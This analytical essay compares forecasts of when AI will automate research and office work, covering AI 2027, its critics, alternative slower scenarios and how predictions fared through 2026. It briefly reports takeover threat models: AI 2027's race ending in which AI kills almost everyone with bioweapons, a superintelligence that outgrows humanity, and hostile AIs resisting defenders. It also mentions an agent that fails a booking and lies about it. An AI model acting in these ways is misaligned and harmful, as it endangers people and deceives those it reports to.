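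Yudkowsky thinks the main error in such forecasts is failing to update on the earlier stages. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster believed, so the forecaster should give them better odds in the fifth. People find this hard to do in advance, even when they know they should, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than experiencing one.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a reader thinks the bottlenecks are equally likely to be weak or strong. If they are weak, each of four steps has a 90% chance of happening on time, and if they are strong, each has a 30% chance. At the outset, any one step has a 60% chance, and four steps at 60% multiply to 13%. But if the first step happens on time, the bottlenecks are more likely to be weak, so the second step's chance rises to 75%. If each earlier step happens on time, the third step's chance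 is 84% and the fourth's is 88%. Multiplying these updated chances gives the correct total of 33%, more than twice as high, from the same starting beliefs about the bottlenecks.

Yudkowsky also thinks people are reluctant to give high probabilities, especially if they have read a lot about overconfidence. Someone who never goes above 90% for any stage can't give an event with twenty stages more than about a 12% chance, however certain it is, so a sceptic can get a low number by adding stages. For the event to have a 90% chance, each stage would need about 99.5%.

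The other error is to ignore alternative routes. Multiplying the stages' probabilities gives the chance that all the stages happen, which equals the chance of the outcome only if there is no other way to reach it.

One surprising election can't show that the method usually fails. Using the markets' combined 74% for the last two stages and keeping Silver's 50% for each of the first four raises the forecast only to 4.6%. Yudkowsky concedes that a low probability might have been reasonable in August 2015.

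Yudkowsky also criticized an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future technology could revive people frozen after death. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that his probabilities were already conditional, as he had explained in a footnote, and that he had considered other routes and found them even less likely. He agreed that updating on imagined successes is hard and that his first version was flawed, because its various "other" categories added up to a 75% chance of failure. But he saw these as reasons to choose the inputs more carefully, and still thought that going through the steps was better than guessing the total.

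Kaufman points out that businesses routinely use this method. A company can predict how many visitors to its website will buy something by estimating how many will click, how many of those will register, and how many of those will pay. This works well because the company can measure each rate from thousands of earlier visitors, but there is no such record of how often automated coding leads to automated research.

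Readers of Yudkowsky's post were divided. One quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used the approach all the time. Another defended part of the criticism of Kaufman, whose numbers implied only about a 3% chance that a body would be frozen and kept properly. This reader argued that if that did happen, a likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also be more likely to develop a way to revive people. Kaufman would have had to think of that and adjust his later estimates.

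So multiplication is valid, and the dispute is about which probabilities to multiply. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that all their figures are conditional and give examples, so it is unfair to accuse them of simply forgetting to use conditional probabilities. They assume that a world on course for transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does. They also assume it would face a higher risk of war and regulation, so conditioning lowers some of their numbers.

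Critics can still argue that "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" doesn't adjust the probability of each step enough for the success of earlier ones. Its 70% estimate for avoiding war depends heavily on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. But that estimate is supposed to apply after chip production has grown massively, and by then much of it might be elsewhere. The first step has the same problem. Raising its probability from 60% to 95% because AI has improved so much since 2023 increases the total only from 0.4% to 0.6% if the other nine stay the same. But some of those should change too, since faster progress than expected in algorithms is also evidence about how well AI will learn and how much it will cost to run.

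### What the scenario's authors claim for their details

*AI 2027* calls its scenario "one of many possible futures" in the introduction and doesn't claim that everything in it will happen. The introduction compares predicting superhuman AI to predicting a third world war. It says that writing out a whole path helps people notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss, and that concrete predictions let readers check later who was right.

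The *AI 2027* team's reply to its critics explains why the story leaves out most setbacks. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. Each probably won't happen, so the story includes none of them. But if the three are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one happens (1 − 0.7^3). A story with no shocks therefore has a 34% chance, which is still higher than any other single combination, as the next most likely have about 15% each. This is one reason most of the authors' median dates were later than 2027, the year they considered most likely.

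Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who agrees with much of the forecast, makes the same point in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. The scenario's authors chose the most plausible next step at each point. People who plan building work or software this way usually finish late, because something always goes wrong. Harms also argues that an unexpected technical breakthrough can't speed things up as much as an unexpected war or strict law can slow them down. He expected people to look back on the scenario as too fast, and wished the authors had warned of this more prominently. In November 2025 the authors added a note about it to the introduction.

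The defence works well for details that the conclusion doesn't need. For example, when some critics doubted that AI could manipulate people as well as it does in the story, the team replied that its overall forecast would be the same without that ability. But the fast timetable depends on automated coding and automated research, so the defence doesn't work for those steps. It also doesn't prevent the effect that Tversky and Kahneman found, because a reader can accept that the story is only one path and still overestimate how likely that path is.

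### Working out a probability for a shortened chain

A reader who wants a probability should start with a dated, checkable conclusion, such as AI doing at least half of today's office work by the end of 2032. The reader can then leave out most of *AI 2027*, including the Chinese plan to steal a model, the protest in Washington and the size of OpenBrain's lead over its competitors. The robots can be left out too, although a conclusion about factories would depend on them.

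Removing a detail from a scenario doesn't change the chance of its conclusion. If the theft has a 50% chance whatever else happens, including it halves the chance of the whole story but doesn't change the chance that office work is automated.

The remaining steps lead from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. The chain below allows more time for them than the scenario does and adds a final step for adoption. Its numbers are invented to show the method.

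| Step | Chance if all earlier steps have happened | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A company automates coding by the end of 2028 | 80% | 80% |
| AI automates the rest of AI research by the end of 2029 | 60% | 48% |
| Superintelligence exists by the end of 2030 | 50% | 24% |
| AI does half of today's office work by the end of 2032 | 50% | 12% |

Each figure in the middle column should reflect what we would learn if the earlier steps succeeded. If a company has automated coding by 2028, its agents must have become much more reliable, which makes automated research more likely than it looks today. A shortage of chips for experiments could still prevent it. The 50% in the last row is higher than the history of computers in offices would suggest, because superintelligence may have existed for two years or more by then and could help firms install it. For comparison with the first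 row, Kokotajlo's median from the AI Futures Project is mid-2028.

The risk of a war or recession could go into these percentages or have its own row, but not both, because the calculation would then count it twice.

The 12% covers only cases in which superintelligence exists by the end of 2030. In the other 76% of cases, ordinary progress might still produce AI that can do half of office work by then. Suppose that happens in a quarter of those cases, and that firms hand over the work by the end of 2032 in a fifth of that quarter. This adds about 4 percentage points (0.76 × 0.25 × 0.2), for a total of about 16%. The remaining 84% includes every case in which firms hand over the work in 2033 or later, as well as those in which they never do.

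The last task is to vary the four estimates and see how the total changes. Raising or lowering any one of them by ten percentage points changes the total by only one to two and a half points. Lowering all four by ten points reduces the total to about 10%, and raising all four by ten points increases it to about 26%. Errors in the same direction are quite likely, because someone who underestimates how well AI can get around bottlenecks will probably do so at every step. It is therefore worth testing the four estimates together, and looking for evidence about what they have in common before refining any one of them.

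## Alternative scenarios with slower change

A few writers have put dates on scenarios slower than *AI 2027*, so readers can check those dates too. These writers disagree about what causes the delay, and one of them co-wrote *AI 2027*.

### A limit in the models themselves

The programmer Taylor Lunt expects language models to stop improving in the ways that matter most. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) makes about twenty predictions for the end of 2027. Lunt predicts that AI will not outperform most coders or AI researchers, will not substantially speed up software projects, and will have taken many jobs in only a few fields. Lunt also expects broad agreement that large language models have plateaued, and expects useful humanoid robots to exist only as demonstrations. Daily life, Lunt predicts, will be much as it was in 2025, apart from more machine-written articles and a market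 for AI companions at least twice as large.

Lunt bases this on a distinction between two kinds of thinking. Shallow thinking is recall and step-by-step reasoning, including arithmetic of any difficulty. Deep thinking is the unconscious mind finding a new and useful connection, as in a clever joke or a scientific breakthrough. Lunt thinks language models have improved almost entirely at shallow thinking, and blames their design. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, passed information through 96 layers to choose each word or part of a word, so it couldn't do a calculation in one go if it needed more steps than that. It also couldn't go back to an earlier layer. Newer models write out their reasoning, which lets them change course. Lunt compares this to solving a problem while losing your memory every ten seconds and keeping only the words you have written down. The comparison overstates the memory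 loss, because a language model can also use its internal results for earlier words.

Lunt's predictions have a year left, but the one about breakthroughs has already failed. Lunt expected AI to produce important scientific breakthroughs only by accident, and dismissed its success at the Mathematical Olympiad because some school pupils can solve those problems in a few hours. That objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis or the other old problems that AI helped to solve in 2026. There is no sign of a plateau either, since METR's time horizons are doubling faster than before. Lunt also estimated the gain in programmers' productivity at under 25%, while technical workers METR surveyed in early 2026 thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

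Lunt's predictions about the wider economy have been more accurate so far. Payroll data show no widespread job losses, and most humanoid robots are still not used in factories or warehouses. So Lunt has been least accurate about what the models can do, and the other predictions were based on that.

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, includes a scenario in which AI reaches a similar ceiling. The models have used up all the good data on the internet, and artificial data is costly and doesn't help much. Agents still struggle with tasks of many steps, partly because people have to write the checks used in training by hand. By 2029 this leads either to a "bright winter" of slower, widely shared AI or to cyberattacks and a public backlash. The think tank presents these as possibilities, not forecasts. The ceiling hadn't appeared by December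 2026, but agents have improved most at work that a computer can score, which shows that the difficulty with checks is real.

### Guesses inside the AI 2027 forecast

Lunt also objects that the calculations behind *AI 2027* are guesses made to look like research. One of them estimates the time needed to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. The forecasters gave a 15% chance that this would need no further work, a 25% chance that it would take two years at human speed, and a 60% chance that it would take five, for an average of 3.5 years. They then reduced this to about 0.3 years to allow for AI speeding up the work, which implies an average speed-up of about 12 times. Lunt looked for the evidence behind one of the five-year figures and found the forecasters' judgement that such an obstacle would take years but not decades.

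Lunt is right that these are guesses, and the forecasters call themselves highly uncertain. But some of the guesses could be badly wrong without changing the forecast much. If the five-year cases took 20 years, the average would rise to 12.5 years and the step would take about 13 months. If the speed-up were only a fifth as large, the step would take 18 months. With both changes, it would take more than five years, and the superhuman researcher would arrive in 2032 instead of August 2027. Errors in the guesses could lengthen the step by years but shorten it by no more than four months.

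### Slow experiments and firms that keep their staff

Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* describes much more capable AI than Lunt expects, but slower economic change than *AI 2027*. Laine published it before *AI 2027*, so it isn't a reply. In the story, Anthropic has AI that is superhuman at coding, mathematics and AI research by 2028. This doesn't lead to an intelligence explosion, because research still requires expensive experiments and the AI isn't much better than people at judging which ones to run. Around 2030, AI is only about as good as people at long projects with no clear measure of success, so people keep directing companies and laboratories.

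By the late 2020s, most office workers in Laine's story oversee AI systems, and many have only a few hours of work a day. Few lose their jobs, because firms can't easily tell which employees hold essential knowledge that nobody has written down, managers like having staff, and profits are high enough that most firms don't need to make cuts. Instead, firms stop hiring and let staff numbers fall as people retire. By 2027, simpler automation has also taken over much of the routine digital work, so more capable agents add less when they arrive.

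New companies run by AI get around some of these delays. In the story, a project of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, uses them to outcompete some health insurers, but many of its other attempts fail because established firms know more about their own businesses than expected. In 2028 the European Union requires people to take part in many corporate and government tasks. The American economy grows by 5% a year in 2031 and 2032.

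Robot production roughly quadruples every year in the early 2030s. In late 2031, OpenAI is shipping household robots at a rate of a million a year, about half the household market, and buyers are also taking several million robots for factories and other uses. If production kept quadrupling each year, it would pass 12 million a year during 2032, more than three years later than in *AI 2027*. By the end of the story, machines on Mars are multiplying fast enough to cover the planet by 2055. AIs still obey people, but competition shapes the world more than anyone's wishes do.

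Readers on LessWrong questioned why so little happens after 2028 in Laine's story. One had calculated that superintelligence would follow within a year of that point, and that a robot economy could be growing as fast as grass a year or two later. In the story, the robot economy seems to double about once a year for decades. Laine replied that AI keeps getting more intelligent, but people hardly notice because almost nothing is held back by a lack of intelligence.

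Laine's predictions for 2026 have held up fairly well. Laine expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem, and it has, although the story credits Google DeepMind and the AI that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis was Anthropic's Claude. Agents are still unreliable at open-ended work, as Laine expected, and judging by payroll data, employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners for jobs exposed to AI. But in the story, firms almost stop hiring new software engineers, while the actual number of American developers reached a record in February 2026. Laine also predicted a market correction near the end of 2026, which is too recent to judge.

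In the story, AI has raised productivity inside Anthropic by 60% by mid-2026. This is far below the twelvefold gain that the company's staff informally report, but close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress. Which figure is the right comparison depends on whether Laine meant the staff's own work or the progress that results from it.

### Too little feedback to learn from

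In Romeo Dean's *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, posted on 6 November 2025, a superhuman coder arrives almost six years later than in *AI 2027*, which Dean co-wrote. Dean wrote the newer scenario on three Sundays and had changed some of the views in it before it appeared.

The delay comes from a shortage of feedback for training. A company can train a model on short coding tasks by running automatic tests, but judging a month's work on a complicated system is slow and expensive. AI companies therefore compete for users, whose corrections they can use as training data. In early 2030, AI is like an unlimited supply of junior programmers, but it makes AI research only 40% faster.

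The economy changes a great deal in the meantime. By late 2028 the four largest AI companies take in $1 trillion a year, and AI does more than 10% of the tasks that made up the 2024 economy, at about a tenth of the cost. About 8% of Americans have lost a job because of AI, but unemployment is only 5% because many have found other work, often at lower pay. By late 2032 AI does around half of the tasks in the 2024 economy, and unemployment has reached 10% (Dean's summary gives 7–8%). China has 200 million robots and makes another 100 million a year.

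In one scenario, AI fully automates coding in January 2033, and the story splits into two endings. In the first, AI invents a way of learning that needs about a thousandth as much data, and an American company has superintelligence by the end of the summer. The superintelligence treats people as toys and eventually outgrows them. In the second, AI has to learn on the job, which takes longer. China builds superintelligence in 2035, keeps control of it, and lets other countries keep their land.

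In the first ending, the move from automated coding to superintelligence takes about eight months, compared with nine in *AI 2027*. Someone could therefore accept Dean's late dates and still expect an equally sudden change.

AI has already reached some of Dean's milestones early. The estimated speed-up at Anthropic is well above the 40% Dean imagined for 2030. Dean also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by early 2030, on a more realistic set of METR tests. On METR's newer tasks, the best public models' 80% time horizon (the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time) is probably between four and a half and nine hours. But those tasks have checkable answers, while Dean had messier work in mind. OpenAI's agents have done much worse on tasks from its own staff, so the shortage of feedback may still be real even though Dean's dates look too late.

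### The dates side by side

| Scenario | Automated AI research | Wide effects on jobs | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | August 2027 | 2028 | Chips for experiments |
| Lunt | Not by the end of 2027 | Not by the end of 2027 | Design of language models |
| Laine | 2028, but people still direct it | About 2030 | Experiments, judgement and slow organisations |
| Dean, fast ending | February 2033 | 2032 | Feedback on long tasks |
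| Dean, slow ending | Late 2034 | 2032 | Feedback, then learning on the job |

In *AI 2027*, AI automates its own research before it changes most other work. In Dean's scenario, millions of people lose their jobs before any laboratory has automated its research. A slow start to AI self-improvement would not necessarily protect office workers' jobs.

In both Laine's and Dean's stories, AI does roughly half or more of today's office work by the end of 2032, without superintelligence. In the four-step calculation for that outcome, routes without superintelligence added only about 4 percentage points. Anyone who finds either story plausible should give such routes more weight.

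### Buterin's case for defence

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts the scenario's fast progress for the sake of argument. He mainly disputes that the leading AI would face a defenceless world.

On timing, Buterin says only that he expects superhuman AI later than 2027 and that his arguments get stronger the longer it takes. He also notes that if time horizons kept doubling every seven months, AI could work alone for the length of a human career by the mid-2030s. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 would reach 80,000 hours, about the length of a career, by about spring 2030.

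In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, although medicine has already cured cancer and ageing. Buterin thinks such advances would also give people much better defences. Cleaner air might cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold, about enough to stop measles. He similarly argues that developers could use AI to find software flaws before attackers do, and that people could have a personal AI to warn them of manipulation.

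Somebody would have to install all this equipment in time. Buterin replies that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that the second AI might be hostile too, and that even six months would probably be too far behind. In the same discussion, Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks a six-month gap would matter less, because building physical infrastructure takes years.

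Slow construction would therefore delay both the attack and the defence, and defenders would benefit most if they started early. Kokotajlo agrees that a longer timetable would help defenders. But Buterin doesn't offer one, so his response is evidence about the danger of a fast transition rather than its likelihood.

### Whether sceptics owe a scenario

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own scenario in three to five pages, ending around 2035. It would describe the defences people could start building now, the point where events diverge from *AI 2027*, and how the hostile AIs then fail to take over. Kokotajlo predicted that Buterin would run into problems. For example, nobody might be able to build the protective AI until 2028, when OpenBrain's systems could already be working against whoever tried. In *AGI Probably Not 2027*, a LessWrong discussion of another critique, an *AI 2027*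 co-author wished that critics would write their own scenarios so that people could compare them directly with *AI 2027*.

Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to write an alternative scenario. They consider this kind of forecasting meaningful only within the superintelligence worldview, and think that choices by people and institutions could still lead to radically different futures. They also find technology easier to predict than its effects on society. Their example is Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, which was very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about the direction of its social effects, as Kokotajlo conceded. They would rather measure what AI can do and how people use it now.

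The *AI 2027* team has pressed the proponents of slower change to describe 2035 or 2045, and considers their lack of a concrete scenario a deficiency in their framework. The complaint is partly fair. The proponents do predict that 2027 will be pretty much like 2025, but they don't specify how much change would prove them wrong. If they never name any milestones, their theory of change over decades could also go untested for decades.

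Writing a scenario can expose assumptions that are easy to miss in a general argument. One reader of Laine's story wondered why growth was only 5% when AI was superhuman at so many things. The explanation was that the AI was weak at long projects, and the reader then asked why AI companies hadn't fixed that by 2031. After writing about China's chip-making machines, Dean talked to experts and decided that the dates in the story were probably too early.

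The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* gives three specific projections instead of full scenarios. The projections differ in how fast AI capabilities grow, and the report lists developments to watch. It also helps to separate forecasts from hopes, as the *AI 2027* team did in July 2026 when it published a positive plan for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the plan as a wish list, so the plan shouldn't count as a revised forecast.

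Lunt's list is the simplest example for a sceptic to follow, because anyone can check most of its predictions at the end of 2027 and Lunt didn't have to write a story. Narayanan and Kapoor could make a similar list for 2035, for instance by predicting the share of work hours in which people will use AI.

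## Scoring both sides' predictions against events

Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors have already signed some dated predictions in a joint statement that Asterisk published in November 2025. The statement grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where people from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Since both sides made the same predictions, a correct one doesn't favour either side. We would learn more from a wrong one, because it would show that people with opposite views of AI's future had made the same mistake.

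### The joint statement a year later

| Prediction | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI spreads gradually through the economy | Until strong AGI | Correct so far |
| Automating parts of AI research speeds it up, but not dramatically | Until strong AGI | In doubt |
| AI can't work by itself for long periods | Until strong AGI | Overtaken for tasks with checkable answers |
| AI beats human experts on most existing benchmarks | 2027 or 2028 | On course |
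| Strong AGI probably doesn't exist yet | Start of 2029 | Open |
| People still do most jobs | Early 2029 | Correct so far |
| AI can't independently discover new science | Early 2029 | Overtaken in mathematics |
| AI may still fail to book a flight reliably | End of 2029 | Open |

The economic predictions have held up, since people use generative AI in only about 6% of American work hours and payroll data show no widespread job losses.

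Both sides thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single general model might outscore the best humans on every capability test in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, without special tuning for each test. These tests include Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software bugs. Both sides called this only "possible", so the prediction is hard to disprove. They were firmer that models would reach this point on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and that prediction is on course. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues had to add much longer tasks to METR's tests to keep up with the models.

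The flight prediction is also hard to prove wrong, because both sides wrote only that they wouldn't be "that surprised" if AI still failed at the end of 2029. One failure they had in mind was getting lost in an airline's website, not booking anything and then lying about it. A fair test would be 300 bookings in a row without such a failure, enough to show a failure rate below 1%.

Whether AI has sped up research "dramatically" depends on the definition. Under the one in Anthropic's safety policy, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI, not extra computing power. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's assessment shows that it already has. If so, the prediction has failed at one company, although the *AI 2027* side had added in a footnote that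 AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

Outsiders can't settle one of the joint statement's most important predictions without better evidence about trends in what companies' AI can do. In the statement, both sides had asked companies to share this information with the public quickly. But Lorica points out that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR also reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

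The prediction about new science proved wrong more than two years before its end date, at least for mathematics. In the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). This result also contradicts the prediction that AI couldn't work by itself for long.

One defence of the prediction is that people chose the problems. Patel quotes Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a good reply, since human mathematicians also become famous for solving problems that someone else posed. The defence is stronger outside mathematics, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents wrote about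 AI research, and laboratory sciences still need people to run most experiments.

### How AI 2027's own predictions fared

*AI 2027* contains many numbers, and its authors have graded them. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, concluded that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. Some of the individual results were:

| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
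|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

For each prediction, the graders compared how fast the real number had moved with how fast it moved in the scenario. The best SWE-bench score, which started at 72%, rose by only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Averaging over categories puts overall progress at 58–66% of the scenario's pace, while averaging over the 15 separate predictions gives 75%. The graders preferred the lower range because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule.

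The score for how much AI was speeding up research on better algorithms was only about 17%, even though the speed-up had grown at roughly the predicted rate. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that its starting estimate had been too high, because METR hadn't yet published the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. Suppose you predict that a child will grow from 120 to 126 centimetres, but the child actually grows from 115 to 121. The child has grown the six centimetres you predicted, but measured from 120, the gain is only one centimetre out of six, or 17%. Reality was still about eight months behind the scenario.

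In August 2026, using later data, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace higher, at 70–90% of the scenario's. They thought its chapter on early 2026, about automated coding, was very accurate, but its chapter on mid-2026 was not. China hadn't merged its AI projects or made the large push for chips that the scenario describes, and leading American companies were less secure against theft and intrusion than it predicted. The scenario's largest error was its prediction of public attention to AI, as measured by a survey.

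Judging by METR's November assessment, AI's effect on the speed of algorithms research, the measure furthest behind schedule in February, was ahead of schedule nine months later. In the scenario, AI makes this research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If better algorithms account for half of progress, as the scenario assumes, AI must have made research on them about 2.4 times as fast. The forecasters hadn't expected this either. In August, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model.

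Part of that swing comes from a change of method. The February grade was based on the forecasters' own best guess, and the November figure on METR's assessment. Neither measured the speed-up directly, so the exact number of months by which events are ahead of or behind the predictions deserves little weight.

Accuracy so far is also weak evidence for the scenario's later predictions. Through the end of 2026, it mostly describes better agents, more revenue and faster coding, which Narayanan and Kapoor could accept. The two sides disagree about what happens once AI automates research, which the scenario places in 2027. The early record does show reasonable skill at forecasting technical trends, and the scenario would deserve much less attention if it had got 2025 and 2026 badly wrong.

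### Who changed their minds

Patel changed position more than most. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

METR's assessment was one reason, and the companies' own figures were another. Over the summer, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by coding agent use went from about $1,000 worth of use a day to more than $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading over 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures show that researchers are handing far more work to AI, but they don't measure how much this speeds up the research.

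Patel's main argument is that a machine that solves hard, well-defined problems should be even more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians. Mathematicians mostly want new ideas and understanding, so such a machine gives them only part of what they value. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method trains a better model, which they can measure. Patel adds that many advances in AI came from combining existing ideas, and cites a researcher who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

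The closest test of this argument went against it. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method, and although they had a clear score to improve, they fell far short of the human method. Those models came out before the ones that impressed Patel most, so repeating the test with newer models would be very useful.

Patel now expects AI research to produce better systems sooner, but has not become equally optimistic about ordinary jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel rejects the idea that a model like GPT-6 could already automate all office work, and still thinks models are less productive because they learn poorly on the job.

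Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the analysis of explosive growth and now works at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil doubts that better AI researchers could keep accelerating progress for long with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. This is the same disagreement as over the elasticity between researchers and computing power, and Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident of a fast result.

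Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If an explosion before 2029 would quickly lead to full automation, Erdil's 20% chance of one leaves a roughly 30% chance that full automation comes between 2029 and 2040. So Erdil takes the fast route seriously but thinks a slower one is more likely. Both guests agreed that the difference between a 20% and a 50% chance matters little for whether the world needs a plan.

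During 2025, Lifland and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, pushed back their median dates for strong AGI: one moved from 2028 to 2030, another from 2031 to 2035, and a third from 2031 to 2033. In 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier again, until all of them expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Others think the reaction to METR's assessment went too far. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, partly withdrew an earlier endorsement of its findings. Tadepalli argues that the assessment is evidence that AI is automating AI research, but that people with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything. METR didn't study that step, which may need data from outside AI research. This is a sound objection to treating the assessment as evidence about every step, but not to bringing the first few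 dates forward.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks many of the people who changed their minds in November were only catching up to the acceleration that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing for months. If so, less new evidence appeared that month than the number of changed minds suggests.

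### Capability forecasts and economic forecasts

Sceptics have predicted AI's abilities less accurately than the size of its effects. Lunt was wrong about scientific breakthroughs, and superforecasters gave AI almost no chance of winning the Olympiad gold medal that it won in 2025. The reviewer at Inference Magazine expected a superhuman coder to make research 1.2 to 3 times as fast. If AI has already made Anthropic's research on algorithms about 2.4 times as fast, the company is in the upper half of that range without a superhuman coder.

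Some sceptical forecasts about capability held up. Marcus doubted that AI could go from stumbling agents to a model great at AI research within the second half of 2025. The AI Futures Project concedes in its grading that by the end of that year AI was helping a lot with coding but much less with the rest of AI research. Marcus also expected agents to keep making silly mistakes for years, and they still do.

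The sceptics' predictions about jobs and output have mostly been right so far. Narayanan and Kapoor expected 2027 to look much like 2025, and most workplaces are on course to do so. But people who predict rapid AGI also expected AI to spread gradually before strong AGI, so this doesn't show that the sceptics understand the economy better. The two sides' economic forecasts start to differ sharply only once AI has automated its own research.

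Revenue is an exception to the pattern. Forecasters surveyed about 2025 expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%, but they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. In early 2026, revenue kept growing faster than in the *AI 2027* scenario. This growth is consistent with slow effects on jobs, since customers can spend a lot on AI before it changes how many people they employ, but it is evidence against the view that firms hardly find AI useful.

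Predictions about construction have a shorter record. Computing power grew mostly on the scenario's schedule in 2025, so companies built data centres about as fast as predicted. The largest single training run may be an exception. The AI Futures Project thought it had not grown substantially since February 2025, but was very unsure. Nobody can yet score the prediction about robot factories, because their construction doesn't start until 2028 in the scenario.

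### What to watch until the end of 2028

Both sides promised in the joint statement to work on measures that would tell their two futures apart in advance. These observations would help:

| What to watch | Favours a fast timetable | Favours a slow one |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at leading laboratories | Three or more times the old rate, mainly because of AI | Stays near twice the old rate, or falls when research chips run short |
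| Share of research that AI leads | Rises, and the pace of progress rises with it | Rises, but the pace doesn't |
| Agents' papers on open-ended questions | Expert reviewers accept several in a row | Reviewers keep rejecting them |
| AI-designed tests for METR | METR's staff start using them | Staff still find few or none useful |
| Skills outside AI research | Improve quickly without new data from the world | Improve only where companies collect such data |
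| Share of American work hours with AI, mid-2028 | About 25%, doubling every year | About 10%, on the current trend |
| Humanoid robots | Most go to factories and warehouses, and output keeps doubling every six to eight months | Most still go to research and entertainment |

The first four rows are about AI research, so their results could support a fast timetable even if results in the last two still supported slow effects. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research regularly, which should make the third row one of the easiest to track. The fifth row bears most directly on Tadepalli's objection.

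On Patel's podcast, Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence for 2027, while Erdil predicted robots that fold laundry at about human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop. Erdil's milestones would probably also be reached if AI advanced as fast as Kokotajlo expects, so reaching them wouldn't show that Erdil was right. Missing them would suggest that both were too optimistic.

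A single year without a breakthrough shouldn't settle the argument. Suppose the chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 is 55% under the fast view and 10% under the slow view, and a reader initially considers the two views equally likely to be right. If the researcher arrives, the fast view's chance of being right rises from 50% to 85%. If 2027 ends without one, it falls to 33%, which is a large drop but far from a refutation.

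The *AI 2027* forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If governments or companies do, a missed date would be weak evidence of bottlenecks. The forecasters should therefore state in advance how large a slowdown would excuse a miss, such as a three-month pause at the leading companies. Otherwise they could blame almost any delay on a deliberate slowdown.
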